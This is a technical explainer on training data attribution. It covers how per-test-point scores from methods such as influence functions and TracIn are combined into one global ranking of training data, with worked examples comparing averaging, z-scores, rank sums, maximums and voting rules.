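# Combining attribution scores from many test points into one ranking of training data

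## Attribution scores and the table they form

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example affected a trained model's output. It works on one input at a time, called the test point (or "query", "validation example" or "target example" in some papers). An attribution score is the number a method assigns to one training example for one test point. Some authors call the field influence analysis or data valuation.

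A score for one test point helps to explain one prediction. People who want to clean a training set or choose data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) usually care about hundreds or thousands of test points but need a single ranking of the training data, so they have to combine the scores. There are several ways to do this, and they can produce quite different rankings from the same scores.

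### The question behind a score

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put the question as a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change if this training example were missing, or if it were slightly different? Leave-one-out retraining is the plainest way to find out. Train the model on all n examples, train it again without example i, and compare the loss of the two models at the test point. (The loss is a number for how wrong the model is, so lower is better.) Write $t_j$ for the test point, $\hat\theta$ for the parameters of the model trained on everything and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for those of the model trained without example i. The score is then

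$$A_{ij} = L(t_j;\hat\theta_{-i}) - L(t_j;\hat\theta),$$

which is how Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define it. The score is positive when the loss goes up without the example, in other words when the example helps.

Scoring a whole training set this way takes n + 1 training runs, but the resulting models can be kept and evaluated on every new test point. Randomness is the worse problem. Two runs on identical data produce different models because their initial parameters and data order differ, and this variation easily hides the effect of one example among many thousands. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, so halving the error quadruples the number of runs. The retraining check in *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution, suggests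 what scale is practical for researchers. It uses a training set of only 1,024 text sequences and removes 50 of them, one at a time. It averages the effects over training seeds, and within each seed the full run and the leave-one-out runs share their initialization and data order.

Leave-one-out also underrates duplicated examples, and more computing cannot fix this. If the training set holds two copies of an example, deleting one changes almost nothing, so both copies get a score near zero even when the pair matters a great deal.

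### Scores from gradients

Practical methods avoid retraining by using gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example points in the direction in parameter space that increases that loss fastest, and a training step moves the parameters the opposite way. If a training example and a test point have gradients that point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on one will lower it on the other too. Below, $g_i$ is the gradient for training example i and $q_j$ is the gradient for test point j, both at the trained parameters.

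**Influence functions** come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning. Suppose example i gets a slightly larger weight ε in the training loss. The best parameters then shift by $-H^{-1}g_i$ per unit of ε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The Hessian registers how strongly the rest of the training data resists a move in each direction. Multiplying the shift by the test gradient gives the change in test loss, and removing the example amounts to setting ε to −1/n. The two minus signs cancel, and removal raises the test loss by about $A_{ij}/n$, with

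$$A_{ij} = q_j^\top H^{-1} g_i .$$

The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Koh and Liang tested the approximation on a logistic regression model for handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the changes measured after retraining.

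That case was favorable. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and parameters at its minimum, and deep networks satisfy neither condition. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores are sensitive to model size and training settings. It also reports that in deep networks the formula appears to track a variant of leave-one-out, which holds the model's other predictions roughly in place, more closely than leave-one-out itself. The Hessian is also enormous (p² entries for a model with p parameters), so every large-scale implementation approximates it. It is reasonable to treat these scores as informative, but not as measured effects.

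**TracIn** does without the Hessian. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the training run itself: each time the model trains on example i, the loss at the test point moves a little, and the example's score is the sum of those drops. Following every step is impractical, so they use saved checkpoints $\theta_c$ of the model, with learning rate $\eta_c$:

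$$A_{ij} = \sum_c \eta_c\, \nabla L(z_i;\theta_c)\cdot\nabla L(t_j;\theta_c),$$

where $z_i$ is the training example. This divides up the fall in test loss between the start and the end of training, which is a different quantity from the effect of dropping an example. Two copies of an influential example both receive credit under TracIn, whereas leave-one-out gives neither any.

With a single checkpoint and a constant learning rate, TracIn reduces to the plain dot product $q_j\cdot g_i$. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) use this form in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. *ICONS* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for vision-language models, derives the same product from the effect of one training step.

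**Gradient cosine** divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{q_j\cdot g_i}{\lVert q_j\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the gradients' directions, not their lengths, so switching to it from the dot product can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose the test gradient is (1, 0) and two training examples have gradients (10, 10) and (1, 0). The dot products are 10 and 1, so the first example ranks higher, but the cosines are about 0.71 and 1, which puts the second example first.

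Two more methods come up often. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation needed for influence functions. It inverts each training example's matrix with a simple closed formula and then averages the inverses, whereas the standard method averages the matrices before inverting. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as linear around its trained parameters, shrinks the gradients by random projection, and averages over several trained models.

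### The attribution matrix

With n training examples and m test points, any of these methods yields n × m scores, which form the attribution matrix A, with one row per training example and one column per test point. Each column ranks the training data for one test point, while each row holds one training example's effects on all the test points. Those effects can differ in sign as well as size. Some papers swap the rows and columns. *STRIDE* (2026), for instance, puts the test points in rows and its 100,000 candidate training examples in columns, so it helps to check the orientation before averaging.

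Computing the scores is usually harder than storing them. A table for 100,000 training examples and 1,000 test points holds 100 million numbers, which fit on a laptop, but Deng and colleagues estimate that the gradient products take on the order of m × n × p operations for a model with p parameters.

Many implementations never build the matrix. The DataInf formula averages the test gradients over the whole validation set, then compares the result with each training gradient. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines a "behavior of interest" as one function of the model's parameters, such as the summed loss over a test set, and scores training data against that function. Either way, the output is one number per training example, already summed or averaged across the test points. This saves a lot of computation, but anyone who wants to try a different rule for combining scores must compute the columns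 separately.

An attribution method can pass the standard tests and still produce a poor combined ranking, because those tests evaluate each test point separately. To compute the linear datamodeling score, proposed by Park and colleagues, researchers train models on random subsets of the data and predict each model's output at a test point by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. They then compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs for each test point and average the correlations. The leave-one-out check in *LoRIF* also uses a rank correlation per test point. Multiplying all of one test point's scores by a thousand would not change either result. It also wouldn't change the ranking within that test point's column, but if scores were then added across columns, that test point would almost entirely determine the combined ranking.

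### Signs

From here on, a positive score means that training on the example lowers the loss at the test point. The formulas above all follow this convention, but some papers use the opposite sign. Koh and Liang measure the effect of giving an example more weight, so a helpful example has a negative score. Multiplying by −1/n to predict the effect of removing the example makes that score positive. Kwon and colleagues keep the original sign and expect mislabeled examples to have the largest values.

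| Source | A positive score means | Harmful examples in a high-to-low sort |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang, upweighting formula | the example raises test loss | top |
| Kwon and colleagues | the example raises test loss | top |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | the example helps | bottom |
| Garima and colleagues | the example helps | bottom |
| Park and colleagues | the example helps | bottom |
| Vitel and Chhabra | the example helps | bottom |

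The last row needs care because Vitel and Chhabra include DataInf among their methods but write its formula with the opposite sign from the original paper by Kwon and colleagues. Combining the original formula with Vitel and Chhabra's instruction to delete the lowest-scoring examples would remove the most helpful data.

The terminology is also inconsistent. Vitel and Chhabra use "least influential" for the examples with the lowest scores, which are the suspected harmful ones. In an illustration by Kwon and colleagues, the same phrase refers to examples whose scores have the smallest absolute value, so they hardly matter either way. A quick way to check the sign of the scores is to score a few training examples on themselves (their self-influence). Training on an example should lower its own loss, so under the convention used here those scores should be positive.

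### From the matrix to a ranking

An aggregator turns each row of A into one number, or the whole matrix into one order. The resulting order of all the training examples is the global ranking. The usual aggregator averages each row, but others use ranks or count votes from the test points. Vitel and Chhabra, who use the term "aggregation operator", compute separate scores for each layer of the network as well as for each validation example. Their rules combine scores across both at once, so their results are partly about layers.

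People build global rankings for three main purposes.

The first is to find label errors. Someone takes the examples that score lowest and checks the labels by hand, so the quality of the ranking matters only as far down the list as that person has time to read. (Rankings by self-influence reverse the direction and put the suspects at the top.)

Removing harmful data also uses the bottom of the ranking, but no one reads the examples. Vitel and Chhabra delete the lowest 30 percent and retrain, so the result depends only on which examples fall below the cutoff, not on their order. Harmful examples are not always mislabeled. Kwon and colleagues point out that a correctly labeled but ambiguous example can have a large influence, which makes it a false alarm for a label checker.

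Selecting helpful data uses only the top of the ranking. *STRIDE* keeps the first 1,000 of its 100,000 candidates and fine-tunes a small language model on them. The order of the remaining candidates doesn't affect the result, so an aggregator's good performance at one end of the ranking is little evidence of how it performs at the other.

All three uses cut the ranking at some point, which requires an assumption when the goal is removal or selection. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) states that the top M examples are the most influential group of size M only if a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. First-order influence functions rely on this assumption and ignore interactions between examples. It often fails for real groups. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite evidence that a group of related examples generally has a larger effect than the sum of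 its members' scores. Near-copies are also a problem for selection, because they tend to score alike and get selected together, even though the second adds little to the first. No aggregator that scores each row separately can correct for this.

### Keeping the test points apart

The final evaluation needs different test points from the ones that produced the ranking, because ranking is a form of fitting. With 100,000 candidates and a few dozen test points, some training examples will match the quirks of those points by luck, and these examples will collect at the top of the ranking. A model trained on them will look better on the test points used for ranking but may do no better on new ones.

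Vitel and Chhabra rank training data using validation examples and measure the retrained model's accuracy on a separate test set, repeating each configuration with ten random seeds. However, they report the best test accuracy. If "best" means the best epoch of a run, the test set helped choose the stopping point, which slightly inflates every configuration's accuracy. *STRIDE* describes scoring training data against a task's "test queries" and then measuring performance on that task's test examples. To the extent that those two sets overlap, the result measures how well the selection serves queries known in advance. That can be a legitimate goal, and every method in the comparison nominally has the same advantage, but a method that focuses on individual queries could benefit more from it.

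Tuning any other setting on the final test score also leaks information, whether the setting is the share of data to remove or the number of votes per test point. Using three separate sets avoids this: one to compute the attribution scores, one to choose the aggregator and its settings, and one held out for the final test.

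## Averaging over test points: what it estimates and where it misleads

Averaging each row is the usual way to turn an attribution matrix into one ranking, and for good reason. The average estimates a training example's effect on average test loss, which is often what people care about, and for gradient-based methods it takes far less computation than the full matrix.

### Why the average is the default

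For influence functions the score is $A_{ij} = q_j^\top H^{-1} g_i$. Only the test gradient $q_j$ changes from one test point to the next, so everything else comes out of the sum:

$$\bar A_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j^\top H^{-1} g_i = \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j\Big)^{\!\top} H^{-1} g_i = \bar q^\top H^{-1} g_i .$$

The average of the test gradients, $\bar q$, is the gradient of the average test loss, so $\bar A_i/n$ estimates how much the average test loss would rise if example i were missing. Deng and colleagues reach the same formula by deriving the influence function for any smooth function of the parameters, and they list the loss on an entire test set as one possible target.

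For a single test point, Koh and Liang compute $H^{-1}q_j$, which is the slow step, and then take its dot product with every training gradient. Averaging the $q_j$ first reduces the slow step to one product, $H^{-1}\bar q$, however many test points there are.

TracIn works the same way at each checkpoint. Because the test gradients change as the model trains, it needs one averaged test gradient per checkpoint. The resulting scores divide the fall in average test loss among the training examples. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) expresses the influence of a whole dataset as a double sum over training and test examples.

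Gradient cosine is an exception, because averaging the scores can give a different ranking from scoring the averaged test gradient. Suppose the test gradients are (10, 0) and (0, 1), and two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each training example has a cosine of 1 with one test point and 0 with the other, so both average 0.5. But the averaged test gradient is (5, 0.5), and its cosines with the two examples are about 0.995 and 0.0995. An "averaged cosine score" in a paper could refer to either calculation.

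For leave-one-out, averaging $L(t_j;\hat\theta_{-i}) - L(t_j;\hat\theta)$ over the test points gives the change in average test loss by definition, without gradients or approximation.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, has the same property. It credits a training example with its average contribution to models trained on subsets of the other data. If V(S) is the performance of a model trained on subset S of the training set D, the value of example i is

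$$\phi_i(V) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} .$$

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) derive this formula, up to a constant factor, from three conditions. An example that never changes performance gets a value of zero, two interchangeable examples get equal values, and values add up whenever performance scores do. They motivate the last condition by arguing that an example's value for predicting two test points should be the sum of its values for predicting each. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) gives the general theorem, which allows any weights, so a weighted average of test points works as well as a plain one.

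Some performance measures cannot be written as an average or sum of contributions from individual test points. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, give fairness and the F-measure as examples. (The F-measure combines precision and recall, which depend on counts over the whole test set.) They instead attribute a "property function" of the model's parameters directly, using that function's gradient in place of $\bar q$. They also argue that even when a measure can be split by test point, scoring the points separately and then combining the results can waste computation.

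### What it costs to keep the test points separate

A rule that isn't linear in the scores, such as one that uses ranks or maximums, needs the scores test point by test point. With 100,000 training examples and 500 test points, the two approaches compare as follows, at four bytes per number:

| | Average only | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-Hessian products | 1 | 500 |
| Dot products with training gradients | 100,000 | 50 million |
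| Stored scores | 0.4 MB | 200 MB |
| Test-side vectors, 10 million parameters | 40 MB | 20 GB |
| Test-side vectors, projected to 4,096 numbers | 16 KB | 8 MB |

The 200 MB of scores is easy to store. Holding 500 test-side vectors in memory is harder, but computing each training gradient only once requires comparing it with all 500 before discarding it. For a model with a billion parameters, the unprojected vectors would take up 2 TB. Random projection reduces them to a manageable size but loses some accuracy.

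The 500 inverse-Hessian products can take little compute or a prohibitive amount, depending on the method. Koh and Liang estimate each product from randomly sampled training examples, and they needed about as many samples as there are training examples. Computing 500 products this way takes about 500 times the work of computing one. Methods that build a reusable approximation to the inverse do most of the work once and can then apply the approximation to every test gradient.

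Bergson, a library for gradient-based attribution of transformers, supports both options. Its *Gradient Preprocessing* guide describes a command that reduces all the test gradients to one mean or sum. The library then scores each training gradient as it computes it, without storing an index of the gradients. The *Gradient Collection* guide shows how to score each test point individually.

### What the average takes for granted

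A plain average gives each of the m test points a weight of 1/m, so a question that appears twice in the test set counts twice. Suppose 900 test points are in English and 100 are in Swahili. A training example that lowers each English loss by 0.1 and raises each Swahili loss by 0.8 has an average score of +0.01, so it looks slightly helpful. That is correct if nine in ten users write in English. If the two languages matter equally, the weighted average is −0.35 and the example should be removed. Reweighting takes no extra compute, because a weighted average of the test gradients still needs only one inverse-Hessian product.

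The choice of test points can make sound data look bad. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient records from 22 British health centers by how much each center's records helped a model predict colon cancer. One center, in Nottingham, received a clearly negative value. They attribute this to age, which was the strongest predictor in the general population but did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients at Nottingham. The records may well have been accurate but didn't match the pattern the model needed for its test patients.

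Averaging also treats one unit of loss as equally important at every test point. In language models, if the loss on an answer is the sum over its tokens (the word pieces the model predicts), a 500-token answer will usually affect the average far more than a five-token one. Dividing by length removes much of that difference. A lower average loss also doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy, because the drop can come from answers the model already gets right.

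### Cancellation and dominance

With two test points, a training example with scores (+5, −5) ties with one that has scores (0, 0), because both average zero. Yet the first has a strong effect on both test points and the second has none. Vitel and Chhabra call this cancellation "compensation" and give it as one of their reasons for looking beyond the average.

Zero is the correct estimate of each example's effect on average loss, but a score near zero doesn't mean that an example has no effect on individual test points. An auditor looking for data that damages one group of users would want to see the −5. Rows with large opposing scores also have unstable averages, because the scores nearly cancel and a slightly different set of test points can shift the result in either direction.

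The other reason Vitel and Chhabra give is dominance, which occurs when a few columns have much larger scores than the rest and almost entirely determine the ranking. Suppose that, across ten test points, example A scores +1 on nine and −20 on the tenth, while example B scores −1 on the same nine and +20 on the tenth. A averages −1.1 and B averages +1.1, so B ranks higher even though A helps with nine of the ten test points.

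Columns this uneven can arise without any bug. For logistic regression with two classes, Koh and Liang's formula multiplies each score by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for the test point. That factor is 0.01 for a test point the model gets right with 99 percent confidence, and 0.99 for one it gets wrong with the same confidence. Other things being equal, the misclassified point's column is 99 times as large. This makes sense if the aim is to lower average loss, because a badly misclassified point's loss can fall the most. But the test label itself may be wrong, and then the highest scores in the largest column of the matrix go to training examples that teach the same mistake.

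Rescaling the columns or replacing scores with ranks limits how much a few columns can dominate the average. A separate problem affects whole rows. The logistic regression formula has a matching factor for the training example, so training examples with high loss get larger scores, positive or negative, in every column. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* likewise notes that the influence of outlier training examples with very large gradients can be overestimated. Multiplying a column by a constant doesn't fix this, because the outliers' scores stay just as large relative to the others in that column.

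### Error from having few test points

The test points are usually a sample from the inputs that matter, so each average has a sampling error. If the scores in row i have standard deviation $s_i$, the standard error of their average over $m$ test points is about $s_i/\sqrt{m}$. Suppose an example's true average effect is 0.1 and its scores have a standard deviation of 2. With 50 test points, the standard error is 0.28, nearly three times the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 400 test points, and putting the effect two standard errors above zero takes 1,600.

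Sorting examples by their average scores makes this worse. Among 100,000 examples with no true effect and roughly independent normal errors, the highest average would typically be more than four standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.28, that is about 1.2, far above the real effect of 0.1. Scores in real data are correlated across examples, so the exact figure would differ.

When a few test points dominate the average, the effective sample size is also smaller. If ten of 500 test points have scores 100 times larger than the others, the average has roughly the sampling error of an average over ten.

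Checking this doesn't require the full matrix. Splitting 500 test points at random into ten batches of 50 and computing one averaged test gradient per batch takes only ten inverse-Hessian products and gives ten scores for each training example. The spread of those scores shows how far the overall average could be off. Comparing the top k from five of the batches with the top k from the other five shows how much of the selection is due to chance.

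Averaging over more test points doesn't reduce errors that all the columns share. In leave-one-out, random differences between two training runs affect the losses at many test points together, so much of that noise remains after averaging, and only more training runs will reduce it. Averaging also doesn't correct a poor approximation in the attribution method, so an average over 10,000 test points could be very precise and still rank the training examples in the wrong order. According to Bergson's documentation, MAGIC's scores correlate above 0.9 with the results of retraining without k examples in "well-behaved settings", using as much compute as three to five training runs. EK-FAC and TrackStar use only as much compute as one or two training runs, but their scores correlate less well.

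### Why the top k may not be the best k

Removing or selecting a group of training examples also involves summing over the group's members, which is less reliable than summing over test points. The k examples with the highest averages are the best group of size k only if their effects add up, and the simplest case in which they don't is when some of the examples are near-copies of each other.

Suppose two near-copies have average scores of 5 each, an unrelated example has a score of 4, and we can select only two examples. Sorting by average score selects both copies. If the second copy adds only 1 once the first is in the training set, the pair contributes 6, while one copy plus the unrelated example would contribute 9.

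Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, study the corresponding removal problem, which is to find the set of at most k training examples whose removal most increases a chosen function of the model. That function could be the average test loss, or its negative if the aim is to find harmful data. They prove that choosing the k examples with the highest scores can fail to find the best set, even in linear regression.

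Part of the failure comes from the influence function. In linear regression, the exact effect of removing example $i$ is the influence estimate divided by $1-h_{ii}$, where $h_{ii}$ is the example's leverage. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is high for examples with unusual inputs. At a leverage of 0.01 the estimate is about 1 percent too small, but at 0.5 the true effect is twice the estimate. The wrong example can therefore rank first.

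Using the exact individual effects doesn't solve the problem. If the training set holds c copies of an example with leverage h, removing all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one, which is always more than c times. With four copies and a leverage of 0.2 the ratio is 16, where adding up the scores would predict 4. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. A cluster of similar examples can therefore sit low in the ranking and still be the most important group in the data.

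Conversely, removing either of two training examples can raise the target, while removing both raises it less than removing the stronger one alone. Hu and colleagues call this "cancellation" too, although here training examples offset each other, rather than test points as in the (+5, −5) case.

These failures depend on the target, and Hu and colleagues chose test inputs that produce them. Averaging over test points does not prevent them in general, though. In linear regression, the average prediction over a set of test points equals the prediction at their mean input, so the same counterexamples can apply to an averaged target.

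One improvement is to remove the top example, refit the model, rescore everything and repeat. Hu and colleagues compared this adaptive procedure with one-pass sorting on a regression dataset about concrete strength, a classification dataset with logistic regression, and handwritten digits with a small neural network. They chose a separate set of examples to remove for each held-out test point. At every set size they tried, the adaptive procedure produced larger effects on average and beat one-pass sorting on more test points than it lost. It can still fail when there are copies, because it may remove the wrong example first and never puts it back. It also takes a lot of compute. In its basic form, removing 30 percent of 100,000 examples would take 30,000 refits. Hu and colleagues used an approximation for the neural network, and they expect the problem to stay hard even for methods that only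 aim for a nearly optimal set.

There is evidence that adding up scores works better than these counterexamples suggest. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of training examples in each, ranging from 0.25 to 25 percent of the data. Some groups shared a feature value or a class, and others consisted of examples with high influence on a test point. The rank correlation between the summed scores and the actual effect of removing the group was between 0.89 and 0.99. The sums usually had the right sign but underestimated the size of the effect. This underestimation did not hold for groups whose removal lowers test loss, which are the ones that matter in data cleaning, so the actual improvement may be smaller than predicted.

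The two results are compatible. A correlation of 0.9 over many varied groups shows that the sums can tell important groups from unimportant ones, though some of that agreement may reflect group size, which varied by a factor of 100. It doesn't show that the group with the highest sum is the best of its size. Hu and colleagues point out that influence estimates can correlate well with true effects overall and still mislead for extreme examples, which are the ones a top-k cut selects. Koh and colleagues also construct cases in which the correlation does not hold, and their experiments cover only convex models. For a deep network, sorting by average score is a reasonable first attempt, but the only way to know what the chosen set does is to retrain with or without it and compare the result with that for a random set of the same size.

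The linear datamodeling score depends on the same additive assumption, and Hu and colleagues ask whether a method that scores well is better at attribution or just fits that assumption more closely.

Grouping near-copies before scoring removes part of the problem. Ley and colleagues define a version of leave-one-out that drops a whole group of training examples and measures the change, so a cluster of near-copies is scored by its joint effect. Their influence-function version is faster, but it adds up the members' individual scores instead of measuring their joint effect.

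## Rules other than the average, with a worked example

Common aggregation rules can produce different rankings even with only five training examples and four test points. Each cell in the matrix below shows an attribution score, followed in parentheses by the training example's rank for that test point, where 1 is the highest score.

| Training example | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
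| A | 3 (2) | 3 (1) | 3 (2) | 5 (3) | 14 |
| B | 9 (1) | −1 (4) | −1 (5) | 0 (4) | 7 |
| C | 0 (4) | 0 (3) | 0 (4) | 30 (1) | 30 |
| D | 1 (3) | 2 (2) | 1 (3) | 20 (2) | 24 |
| E | −4 (5) | −4 (5) | 4 (1) | −10 (5) | −14 |

A helps a little with every test point. B helps mainly with t1, and C helps only with t4. D helps everywhere but mostly with t4, while E hurts three of the four test points. The average ranks them in the same order as their sums, C, D, A, B, E. t4 strongly affects this order because its scores range from −10 to 30, while those of t2 range from −4 to 3. Without t4, the order would be A, B, D, C, E.

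If the scores are accurate and the aim is the lowest average loss, C should rank first. The rules below suit other aims, or cases where a score of 5 may not mean the same thing at t4 as at t2.

### Maximum and sum of squares

The maximum scores each example by its largest benefit at any one test point:

$$M_i = \max_j A_{ij}.$$

Taking the maximum ignores every other score in the row, including the negative ones. The five maximums are 5, 9, 30, 20 and 4, so the order is C D B A E. B overtakes A because of its 9 at t1, even though A helps on every test point. E is last, but only one point behind A, even though it hurts three test points.

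The maximum makes sense when different test points depend on different training data, because a training example that is essential for one of them may have an unremarkable average score. But noise tends to inflate the maximum of many scores. With 500 test points and independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, a training example that has no effect on any of them would typically have a maximum score of about 3.

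"Maximum" can refer to two different calculations. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) takes the maximum over individual test points, calls this rule "doubly greedy" and credits it to LESS, a gradient-based method for choosing fine-tuning data. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *ICONS* describe LESS as averaging within each task and then taking the maximum over tasks. If t1 and t2 formed one task and t3 and t4 another, the second calculation would lower E's maximum from 4 to −3, and A and B would tie at 4.

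The sum of squares,

$$Q_i = \sum_j A_{ij}^2,$$

has a long history in regression, where statisticians know a version of it as Cook's distance. R. Dennis Cook proposed it in 1977 as a way to find observations that have an unusual effect on a fitted model:

$$D_i = \frac{\sum_j \big(\hat y_j - \hat y_{j(i)}\big)^2}{p\,s^2}.$$

Here $\hat y_j$ is the model's prediction for observation j, $\hat y_{j(i)}$ is the prediction after refitting without observation i, p is the number of coefficients and s² is the estimated error variance. The denominator is the same for every i, so the ranking depends only on the squared changes. The test points are the training observations, and the changes are in predictions, not in losses.

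In the example, the sums of squares for A to E are 52, 83, 900, 406 and 148, which gives the ranking C, D, E, B, A. E climbs to third and A drops to last. Squaring magnifies large scores and discards the sign, so E's −10 counts as much as a +10 would. The rule therefore can't be used to decide what to keep and what to delete, but it is useful to someone who wants to inspect the data that moves the model most. It also avoids cancellation, since a row of (+5, −5) gets 50 while (0, 0) gets 0.

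Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, score training examples using two sets of math questions, those that a model got right only after fine-tuning and those that it got wrong only after fine-tuning. For each training example, they average the scores within each set, square each average while keeping its sign, divide by a scale factor for the set, and subtract the second result from the first. Signed squaring would not change a ranking based on one set alone, so it matters only in the subtraction, where it gives extreme averages more weight.

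### Column normalization

Column normalization rescales the scores of each test point. It keeps the order of the training examples within the column and changes how much the column counts when someone adds across the row. Dai and colleagues use z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a score lies above the column's mean. Averaging them gives

$$Z_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

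where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of column j. They normalize because they found that scores for some tasks were larger than for others by orders of magnitude. Average scores also differed widely between test points of the same task, so they rescale each test point separately and not just each task.

The standard deviations in the example are 4.8, 2.7, 2.1 and 16.0. The average z-scores are 0.47 for A, 0.26 for D, 0.07 for C, −0.14 for B and −0.65 for E, so the order is A, D, C, B, E. C falls from first to third because its score of 30 at t4 is only 1.3 standard deviations above that column's mean.

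Subtracting $\mu_j$ shifts every example's score by the same amount, so only dividing by $\sigma_j$ affects the order. The average z-score therefore ranks examples like a weighted average with weights $1/\sigma_j$. One unit of score at t3 counts about 7.7 times as much as one unit at t4. For gradient-based methods, this also means z-scoring doesn't require the full matrix. Scoring a random sample of training examples against every test point is enough to estimate the $\sigma_j$, and then a single weighted test gradient gives the ranking.

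The subtraction does matter to anyone who cuts the ranking at zero, because an example with a negative average z-score helps less than the typical example but isn't necessarily harmful. B has a negative average z-score, but its sum is +7, so it lowers the average loss.

Z-scores have two other weaknesses. First, they put columns on a common scale but don't limit the influence of an outlier within a column. The largest possible z-score among n examples is $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, or about 316 for 100,000 examples, so one extreme score can still outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Second, scores with similar ranks in different columns will have similar values after normalization, as Dai and colleagues expect, only if the columns' distributions have similar shapes.

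Z-scores also give every column the same spread, even if it holds no information. If the model already gets a test point right with near certainty, that point's scores are tiny and may be mostly numerical error. Z-scoring gives that error as much weight as the scores of a test point the model still predicts poorly. Rank-based rules have the same problem.

### Rules based on ranks

Replacing each score with its rank removes differences in scale altogether. Write $R_{ij}$ for the rank of example i at test point j, with 1 for the highest score. The **rank sum** is

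$$S_i = \sum_j R_{ij},$$

and the lowest total comes first. Vitel and Chhabra count how many training examples score below example i, so their version puts the highest total first, but without ties the order is the same. The rank sums are 8 for A, 14 for B, 12 for C, 10 for D and 16 for E, which again gives A D C B E.

The rank sum favors examples that do well at many test points. A wins because it never ranks below third. C beats D by ten units at t4, and D beats C by one unit at t3, but each margin counts as one place. D also gains a place on C at both t1 and t2, so it finishes ahead of C.

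Rank sums and average z-scores agree here, but they don't always. If C's score at t4 rose from 30 to 300, the rank sums would stay the same, while the z-scores would put C ahead of D. This is a good reason to prefer ranks when very large scores are probably errors and z-scores when they are probably real.

Vitel and Chhabra also leave out every test point the model gets wrong. This removes most test points with wrong labels, but may also remove the test points whose predictions harmful training data has damaged most.

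A ranking needs a rule for ties when a method gives many examples the same score. *STRIDE* sets about two thirds of the scores to exactly zero on its FLAN fine-tuning data. If software breaks those ties by position in the file, the ranking partly reflects file order. Giving tied examples the same rank avoids this.

**Best rank** keeps only the highest place an example reaches:

$$b_i = \min_j R_{ij}.$$

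Under best rank, A, B, C and E tie for first because each ranks first at some test point. E does so only at t3. D comes last because it never ranks higher than second, which it does at t2 and t4, although it is second overall under both the average and the rank sum. Like the maximum, best rank ignores any harm to other test points, but it prevents a column with large scores from dominating the ranking.

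Such ties are common in real data too, because up to m examples can share each rank. *STRIDE* uses best rank to choose 1,000 training examples for each of 66 tasks. Its FLAN evaluation has 6,520 test queries, or about 99 per task if they are evenly spread. Up to 99 examples could then share each rank. If the queries' top-ranked examples did not overlap, the selection would reach 1,000 at about rank 11, and the tie-breaking rule would determine which examples at that rank were included.

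*STRIDE* credits the procedure to *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), which introduced the attribution method AirRep. That paper, however, describes ranking examples by their maximum score over the test points. In the five-example matrix, D ranks second by maximum score but last by best rank, so anyone comparing results from the two papers should check which rule the code uses.

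**Positional voting** looks only at the bottom of each column. Each test point gives k votes to its lowest-scoring training example, k−1 to the next, and so on down to zero. If $L_{ij}$ is the number of training examples that score below example i at test point j, the votes against example i are

$$V_i = \sum_j \max(k - L_{ij},\, 0).$$

With k = 2, E gets 6 votes, B gets 4 and C gets 2, while A and D get none. C gets its votes at t1 and t3, where its score is zero but most other examples score higher. A vote against an example means only that it ranks low, not that it does harm.

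In the vote, unlike the rank sum, a high rank can't make up for a low one. Ranking first at t3 instead of last improves E's rank sum by four. In the vote, ranking first there is no better than ranking third, because both receive zero votes.

The choice of k determines how much of each column counts. With k = 1, only last places count, so E gets three votes and B gets one. With k = 3, E gets 9 votes, B 7, C 5, D 2 and A 1, which breaks the tie at the top. From k = 4 upward, the rule gives the same order as the rank sum in this example. Vitel and Chhabra set k to the number of training examples they plan to remove. If they plan to remove 3,000 out of 10,000, an example gets votes only in columns where it ranks in the bottom 30 percent.

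**Threshold votes** do the opposite and count how often an example reaches the top of a column:

$$T_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[A_{ij} \ge \tau_j].$$

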